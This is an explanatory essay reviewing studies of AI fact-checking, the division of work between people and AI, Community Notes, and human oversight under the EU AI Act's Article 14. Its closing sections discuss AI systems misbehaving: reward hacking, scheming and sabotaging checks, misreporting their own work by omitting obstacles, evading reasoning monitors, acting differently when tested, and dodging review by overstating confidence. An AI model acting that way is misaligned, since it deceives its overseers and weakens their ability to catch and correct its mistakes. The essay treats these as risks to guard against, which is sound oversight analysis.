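These averages count each statement the AI decided as zero seconds. The AI referred about 45% of statements to people, so an average of 20 seconds across all statements means people spent about 44 seconds on each one they received. They therefore worked at their usual pace, but on fewer than half the statements. Selective referral without advice took even less time because it sent people a narrower range of statements.

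An organization could also spend the saved time on the difficult claims. If it kept the original budget of 44.6 seconds per statement, people would have more than a minute and a half for each statement referred to them. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the extra time would make people more accurate.

With a better AI, full delegation saves less human time compared with selective referral. GPT-5.6 Sol would refer 13.9% of the statements to people, which would take about 6 seconds of human time per statement when averaged over all statements, so full delegation could save only that much.

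These figures exclude the work of setting up the system. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated GPT-4o with tens of thousands of statements that people had already labeled. An organization without such a collection would have to pay people to create one and update it as the mix of claims changed.

### Do people get worse at checking on their own?

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab followed people for a month to see whether talking to an AI taught them to spot fake news. They recruited 105 people in the US and UK and analyzed the 67 who completed all three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and passed the attention checks.

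In each session, participants judged four news items, each a headline with a picture. Two were real and two were AI-generated fakes. Participants then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could search the web and had instructions to persuade them of the right answer. After the discussion, they judged the same items again, and finally they judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers had removed the items the chatbot got wrong in testing, so its advice was unusually reliable.

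| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with before using it in the same session | +21.3 points |
| New items after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 points |
| Items before using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8 points, not significant |

The 15-point drop came almost entirely from fake items. Participants recognized real news about as well in week 4 as in week 0.

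This drop is weaker evidence of lost skill than it seems. Participants judged those items right after talking to the chatbot, when they may have been tired or still used to relying on it. Their accuracy at the start of a session, two weeks after they had last used the chatbot, is a better measure of lasting skill. That accuracy fell by 6.8 points, but the uncertainty range runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

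The study also had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot. Rani and colleagues compared participants only with their own earlier results, so boredom or harder items in the last session could explain some or all of the decline. Still, the study suggests that a month of occasional conversations with an accurate chatbot did not make people noticeably better on their own.

Many participants thought otherwise. Eighteen of the 67 doubted the chatbot at first but later said it had taught them something. Another participant said they were "fairly passive in this process" because the chatbot had checked the stories across several sources.

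Some styles of conversation may do less harm than others. Rani and colleagues used an AI to sort the conversations by the chatbot's strategies. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). They did slightly worse while talking to it, though that could be chance. Participants whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be less accurate before using it (−0.31).

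This fits the idea that people learn more when they do some of the reasoning themselves. But the researchers did not assign the styles at random, and the chatbot adapted to what people wrote, so it may have asked more questions of people who already reasoned well. Guiding questions were more strongly correlated with accuracy before the chatbot joined (0.46) than with accuracy afterwards. The researchers also tested many strategies, so a few would probably have looked significant by chance.

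Skill loss would especially hurt selective referral, which needs people who can beat the AI on its hardest claims. If the 6.8-point decline were real and carried over to referred claims, selective referral would go from 1.6 points above full delegation to about 1.5 points below it in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. In the study by Jain and colleagues, where fewer claims were referred but people had a larger lead over the AI on them, the gain would shrink from 1.6 points to 0.6.

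An organization might not notice a decline in people's accuracy, because it has no reference labels for the claims it refers to them. To find out, it would have to test them on claims with known answers, without showing them the AI's output. If their accuracy had fallen, the AI should decide more of the claims itself.

However, the chatbot study is closer to the advised-human arrangement than to selective referral, because participants discussed every item with an AI before their second verdict. People who receive referred claims without the AI's verdict must still do their own checking, and Jain and colleagues' raters seem to have improved with practice. The greater danger under selective referral may be too little practice. With Sol, people would see only about one claim in seven, and under full delegation they would see none. An organization that later needed human checkers again might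 have nobody with recent experience.

### Do readers believe an AI's verdict?

An accurate verdict does not help readers who ignore or misunderstand it. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* describes an early experiment in which 2,159 American participants saw 20 true and 20 false political headlines. ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks did not help readers tell the true headlines from the false ones.

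The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Fact-checks written by humans raised it by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

ChatGPT's 90% success rate on false headlines is misleading because it did so badly on true ones. It labeled only 3 of the 20 true headlines as true, 4 as false and 13 as unsure. Belief in the 4 it mislabeled as false fell by 13 points. The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, by almost 16 points, and hardly changed belief in false ones. ChatGPT therefore did worst at confirming true headlines, where the human fact-checks helped readers most. A newer model that could confirm true headlines might do much better.

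Some readers didn't want the help. When readers had to click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened most of them. The other half opened an average of 7.5 out of 40.

This experiment can't show whether readers objected to the AI as a source, because ChatGPT's fact-checks also differed from the human ones in content. The researchers also told one group that its fact-checks came from ChatGPT, but didn't tell the other group that humans had written theirs. Three other studies looked at the effect of the source more directly, and their results conflict.

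University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* reports on two experiments with a total of 370 social media users in the US and UK. Guohou Shan, Sunil Wattal and Jason Thatcher showed them true and false posts on subjects such as vaccines, immigration and taxes. They varied whether an AI, a human or nobody had checked a post, and whether the post came from a reputable source. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to AI and human fact-checks, and often gave more weight to the news source's reputation.

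Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* describes a study in which Mengqi Liao and colleagues showed six headlines to 291 people in the US. The label on a post attributed the fact-check to an AI or to humans. It came with an explanation that cited contradicting evidence, an explanation that pointed out suspicious wording, or no explanation. Participants trusted the two kinds of fact-checker equally overall. They assumed that an AI was objective and accurate but also that it lacked human judgment, and the effects of these beliefs on trust canceled out. They preferred some explanation to none.

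*Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) also included fact-checks attributed to a human and an AI working together. The study's 480 participants saw fact-based or logic-based corrections on health or social topics. Participants thought less of the AI's fact-checks than of the human ones, but rated the joint ones higher in quality.

| Study | Outcome | AI compared with humans |
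|---|---|---|
| University of Colorado Boulder | Belief in false news | AI reduced it more, mainly among progressives |
| Penn State | Trust | No overall difference |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perceived quality and attitudes | AI did worse |

The studies may conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. A reader can think an AI's fact-check is poorly done and still become less likely to believe the story. The Colorado result also suggests that the average depends on how many progressives take part. That study used news stories from 2020 and 2022, and attitudes to AI may have changed since chatbots became common.

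If the result for joint fact-checks holds up, involving a person could make a verdict more credible without making it more accurate. But these participants responded to a description of who had done the checking, so the experiment doesn't show how readers would react to learning that the person had merely approved the AI's verdict.

### What happens when the AI writes and people decide?

On X, AI now writes many of the fact-checks, but people decide which ones readers see. A Community Note is a short correction or piece of context, usually with sources, that appears under a post. Volunteers propose notes and others rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, developers have also been able to run AI systems that propose notes. X labels these notes as AI-generated and puts them through the same rating process.

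Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on the platform. It used Grok to search the web and X, and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, write one. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings.

Raters scored each note 0 (not helpful), 0.5 (somewhat helpful) or 1 (helpful). Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than those written by people. Li and Bakker estimate that the AI's lead was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. There was a similar political divide in the Colorado experiments.

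Despite the better ratings, X showed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers could not respond to a post until enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Having fewer ratings lowers a note's score, so Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes then scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have qualified for display could be due to chance.

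The AI's lead also looks small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post. Raters scored the two notes the same in 71% of these comparisons, the AI note higher in 16%, and the human note higher in 13%.

Raters preferred the AI's sources and more neutral language, but its notes had no apparent advantage in accuracy. Among raters who had reservations about a note, 24% marked the AI's notes as incorrect and 23% marked human notes that way. Their most distinctive complaint about the AI's notes was that a note wasn't needed, which they made in 37% of these ratings for the AI and 26% for humans. The AI often mistook a joke or an opinion for a factual claim. Experiments that give participants a claim to check can't detect this kind of mistake.

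R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all the AI writers on X from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of the AI writers' notes and 8.9% of human notes, the reverse of Li and Bakker's result. But the AI and human notes weren't all on the same posts. AI writers work from posts that users have already flagged, while many human notes deal with cryptocurrency spam, which AI writers mostly don't address. Li and Bakker's result is therefore better evidence of how the notes themselves compare.

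The R Street figures are more useful for showing how much human work the system needs. It took 304 ratings to get one AI note displayed and 908 for one human note. Even so, volunteers can't keep up. Based on the reported rates, about four in five AI notes never received a final verdict, because they had too few ratings or support from only one political side. The rest waited a median of six hours. Leaving the last word with people therefore delays corrections and may keep many good ones from readers.

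X's own team has tried to use the ratings more efficiently. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, discards weak drafts and deletes notes that raters are scoring poorly. In June 2026, this AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X displayed while using 22% of the ratings. Collaborative notes, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), involve people earlier. An AI writes a draft, contributors rate it and give feedback, and the note can then be revised.

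People still control which notes appear, but a few AI systems now have a large influence on which notes they can choose from. The online publication Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues found that in June, 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. At least up to March, AI writers seem to have added to human work without replacing it, since the number of human notes stayed roughly stable.

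Training an AI on past ratings could also teach it to write what raters like, whether or not it is true. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, which suggests that raters can be good judges of accuracy. But the study covered only one subject, and its finding may not apply to notes written by an AI that learned from raters' preferences. Checking a random sample of displayed AI notes against independent reference labels would show how often raters approve notes that are convincing but wrong.

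## What do the experiments imply for human oversight of AI decisions?

A common safeguard is to have a person approve each of an AI's recommendations, such as whom to hire or which loan to refuse. That person is an advised human. In the experiment on Wikipedia statements, advised humans were only as accurate as the AI, and Agarwal and colleagues predict that they would lower a 2026 model's accuracy by 3.4 points. People would probably do more good by deciding selected cases and auditing a random sample of the rest. Whether that holds outside fact-checking depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on whether the AI can be trusted.

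### What does EU law require of an overseer?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, while they are running. Fact-checking is not on the list of high-risk uses. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a person does not have to approve every decision, with one exception. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, override it and stop it, to a degree that suits the risk.

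Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left it unchanged but postponed it, after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

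The table compares what overseers should be able to do under Article 14 with what people did in the experiments.

| Overseers should be able to | What people did |
|---|---|
| Understand what the AI can and can't do | Fact-checkers knew that GPT-4o's assessments were calibrated, but still overruled it when it was confident |
| Stay aware that they may rely on it too much | Jain and colleagues' raters read several warnings, but still followed wrong verdicts |
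| Interpret its output correctly | Radiologists treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own |
| Override it | When fact-checkers overruled a confident GPT-4o, they were wrong more often than right |

Article 14 names over-reliance as a danger but not under-reliance, which did more damage in the Wikipedia experiment. Training that only warns overseers about trusting AI too much could lead them to reject even more of its correct decisions.

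Under Article 14, oversight should reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that remain after the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. Average accuracy is therefore an imperfect test of an overseer, whose job is to catch harmful mistakes that the other requirements didn't prevent. An organization could test how well an overseer does this by slipping decisions with known answers into their normal work and counting both the mistakes caught and the correct decisions overturned.

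The exception concerns AI that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent. Both would confirm a correct match 56% of the time (0.75²) and a false match 6% of the time (0.25²). The rule would then block most false matches but reject almost half of the correct ones, which makes sense only if acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one. If both people tend to make the same mistakes, more false matches get through. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

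### Why might a reviewer stop checking?

Requiring people to approve every AI decision doesn't ensure that they examine each one. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows mathematically that a perfectly rational worker may stop checking an AI's work even when the employer would want the checks to continue.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a check takes one minute and catches 60% of the AI's mistakes, and that the reviewer considers each mistake caught worth 20 minutes of work. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, an average check is worth

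0.10 × 0.60 × 20 = 1.2 minutes

to the reviewer, slightly more than it costs. If the AI improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, the check is worth 0.12 minutes, and the reviewer is better off approving everything unread. But if each mistake costs the employer the equivalent of 200 minutes, the check is still worth 1.2 minutes to the employer.

In the full model, workers also choose how carefully to check and whether to do the task themselves. They switch abruptly from one way of working to another, so two people with almost the same ability to spot errors may behave very differently. For some workers, a better AI leads to worse results for the employer.

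This is theory, and the participants who checked Wikipedia statements did keep checking. But bonuses and immediate feedback gave them a reason to. Someone on a fixed salary who approves hundreds of decisions a day, and rarely hears how they turned out, has less reason to look closely.

### What if one mistake is worse than the other?

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in many decisions some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an AI gives a claim a 25% chance of being true, and a person would judge it correctly 70% of the time, whether it is true or false. If calling a true claim false is as bad as calling a false claim true, the AI should decide, because it would answer "false" and be wrong 25% of the time, while the person would be wrong 30%.

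Now suppose that labeling a true claim false costs five times as much as labeling a false claim true. The AI's answer "false" has an expected cost of 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. Answering "true" costs only 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so a well-designed system would now give that verdict, even though it is probably wrong. The person's expected cost is

0.25 × 0.30 × 5 + 0.75 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.60,

so the person should make the final call.

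The table repeats the calculation for two other assessments. The AI always gives whichever verdict has the lower expected cost.

| AI's assessment | Equal costs: AI | Equal costs: person | Unequal costs: AI | Unequal costs: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.10** | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.42** |
| 25% | **0.25** | 0.30 | 0.75 | **0.60** |
| 50% | 0.50 | **0.30** | **0.50** | 0.90 |

If calling a true claim false is as bad as calling a false claim true, people should check the claims that the AI rates between 30% and 70% likely to be true. If calling a true claim false is worse, they should check those rated between about 8% and 32%. In this second case, a person should check a claim that the AI is 90% sure is false, while the AI should label a 50% claim "true" on its own. A threshold based only on the AI's confidence would assign both claims to the wrong decision-maker.

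The general rule uses x for the AI's assessment, h for the person's accuracy, and c for how many times worse it is to call a true claim false than the reverse. A person should decide if

1 − h < cx / (cx + 1 − x) < h.

The rule assumes that people are equally good at recognizing true and false claims, but they often aren't. For instance, the participants who judged an AI lie detector's output were reluctant to call anyone a liar. An organization would need to measure its staff's accuracy on true and false claims separately. It should also tell them how harmful each kind of mistake would be, so they can demand more evidence before giving the riskier verdict.

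Before the system can divide the work, someone has to choose the value of c, which is how much worse it is to accuse an honest person than to believe a liar. That is a value judgment, so no experiment can supply it.

### How can people find mistakes the AI is sure about?

Under selective referral, people never see the AI's confident mistakes. Adjusting the confidence threshold won't help much if the AI is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, as Xu and colleagues found on questions about deception.

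A random audit can find such mistakes. The organization randomly selects decisions the AI made alone, regardless of the AI's confidence, and has people check them carefully. If the AI's error rate is p, the chance that n audited cases contain no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 audited cases contain no errors, the organization can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

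Even then, a 1% error rate in 100,000 decisions means 1,000 mistakes, and an audit of 300 cases would correct only about three of them. The audit is mainly useful for showing whether the AI is deciding too many cases, or whether people should decide some kinds of cases no matter how confident the AI is.

Most audits will find some mistakes. Judged by the database's labels, GPT-5.6 Sol would be wrong on 8% to 11% of the Wikipedia statements it decided alone, or about 23 to 32 in a sample of 300. An audit that found 24 mistakes in 300 cases would put the true error rate between about 5% and 12%.

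These calculations assume that the auditors recognize every mistake. When the AI was wrong about a doubtful sentence, Jain and colleagues' unaided raters were right 61.5% of the time, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right only about 45% of the time. If auditors caught confident mistakes at the same rates, finding no errors in 300 cases would show only that the error rate was below 1.6% if they worked unaided, or below 2.2% if they saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Unaided raters also disagreed with more than a quarter of the AI's correct verdicts on doubtful sentences, so someone more careful would have to review their objections.

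Auditors should therefore reach their own verdict before they see the AI's, and have far more than 45 seconds to do it. At ten minutes a case, 300 cases take 50 hours, which is little for an organization that makes 100,000 decisions. The audits also produce labeled cases for recalibrating the AI and keep people in practice. But audits happen after decisions take effect, so someone has to check dangerous and irreversible decisions beforehand.

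### Do the other arguments for keeping people involved hold up?

Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes better at judging most things. They argue that people have different weaknesses from AI, that AI must follow human values, and that an AI may not be trustworthy.

People and AI make different mistakes, though rules based on confidence could rarely identify the cases where people were right and the AI was wrong. This difference may be a stronger reason to involve people when something is trying to exploit the checker's weaknesses. An AI in training can learn to earn good ratings without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. A trick that fools an AI rater may not fool a person, and vice versa. The fact-checking experiments didn't test this, because nobody adapted the claims to get past a particular checker. In Shi and colleagues'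 data, though, an AI's errors overlapped less with people's than with another AI's, which is at least encouraging.

The argument from values starts from the premise that people are the authority on what they want. An AI may predict their preferences well in familiar situations, but Jain and colleagues doubt that it could do so in completely new ones without asking them. There is some evidence for this from Community Notes, where an AI writer often corrected jokes that raters thought needed no note.

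But a reviewer who approves each decision is one person, whose preferences may not match those of the people affected. People can also express their values without judging every case, for example by deciding how much worse one kind of error is than another. Jain and colleagues themselves expect that people's role may shift toward writing the rules for AI raters and testing how well the raters follow them. The argument therefore supports human control over the rules, and human judgment in unfamiliar cases, more than human approval of every decision.

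The argument from trust is that a capable AI might scheme, secretly pursuing its own goals and sabotaging the checks on it. People can scheme too, but societies have long experience of deciding whom to trust and guarding against those who abuse that trust. This is a good reason not to give an AI sole control over important decisions, but a weaker reason to have a person check every decision. The person would have to notice the sabotage, and in Xu and colleagues' tests of deception, adding people's verdicts did not improve on the AI's. Safeguards that don't depend on spotting individual lies, such as limits on what the AI can do and a way to shut it off, may be more reliable.

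Jain and colleagues also write that without complementarity there would be little reason to keep people in most decisions, and that effective oversight under Article 14 requires it. These claims are stronger than their arguments support. If the AI might be untrustworthy, a person who usually lowers accuracy by a few points could still be worth keeping to help prevent a disaster, provided that the person would recognize one. Article 14 also does not state that an overseer and an AI together must be more accurate than the AI alone.

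### Where do people still judge better?

Experienced researchers still seem better than AI at judging proposals for AI safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals such researchers would prefer. The question matters because AI companies may want to automate safety research, and choosing a poor project can waste months.

An AI, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers felt strongly confident in their preference.

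Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done no better than guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did very well on Wikipedia statements, and Anthropic's Opus 5 both scored near chance. Both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so general ability does not seem to guarantee agreement with experts on this task.

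People had a built-in advantage, however, because the reference labels were researchers' own preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so an AI that disagreed with the researchers would score badly even if its choices led to better research. The researchers also disagreed with each other. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterward for confident preferences. The 77% applies to pairs with a clear gap in scores.

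Part of the AI's difficulty may also be easy to fix. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it.

AI does much better on questions that experimental results can settle. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate AI programmed and ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best expert attempts with less than half the computing power, and its cost per run was about a thirtieth of the experts' average.

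The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different skills. In one, the model had to predict what experts would prefer, and in the other it could try an idea and see whether the score went up. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues for dividing safety research in a similar way, so that even an untrusted AI could work on problems with a numerical result that anyone can verify, while people decide what to measure and why. The proposal is sensible as long as the result is hard to fake. If an AI can raise the score without solving the problem, someone still has to check how it did so.

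### What does not carry over from fact-checking?

In the fact-checking experiments, the AI made mistakes but had no stake in the verdict, whereas an AI that people oversee may be reporting on its own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on two models from November 2026. The report found that both models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when they described what they had done. One was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

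Some of the methods that worked for fact-checking are less reliable when the AI may be hiding something from its overseer. Under selective referral, the AI could avoid review just by reporting high confidence. Showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict worked because the quotations were genuine and usually useful. Software can guarantee that a quotation is genuine, but not that the AI has included the most important one. The overseer therefore needs evidence from another source, such as a log that the AI can't edit.

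Test results may also be misleading if an AI recognizes that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous model. Random audits are less vulnerable to this because auditors can choose from real decisions the AI has already made, so it can't know in advance which ones they will check.

The experiments measured accuracy on a fixed set of questions, but a developer who uses ratings to train an AI rewards whatever the raters approve. If the raters consistently miss one kind of mistake, training can make that mistake more common, so even very accurate ratings may be unsuitable for training. Xu and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when human input keeps ratings reliable as an AI is trained on them.

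Many decisions also have no reference label, so nobody can calibrate the AI, measure how often people outperform it, or calculate where the threshold should be. An audit of these decisions measures only how often the auditor and the AI disagree. Discussion can make human judgments more consistent, as it did for the research proposals, but consistent judgments can still be wrong.

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, but only for some cases. A lender eventually learns whether the borrowers it approved repay their loans, but never whether those it rejected would have. An AI that rejects good borrowers could therefore look very accurate for years. To detect this, the lender would have to approve a few rejected applications at random and see who repays. That is affordable for small loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to test an AI that advises on bail.
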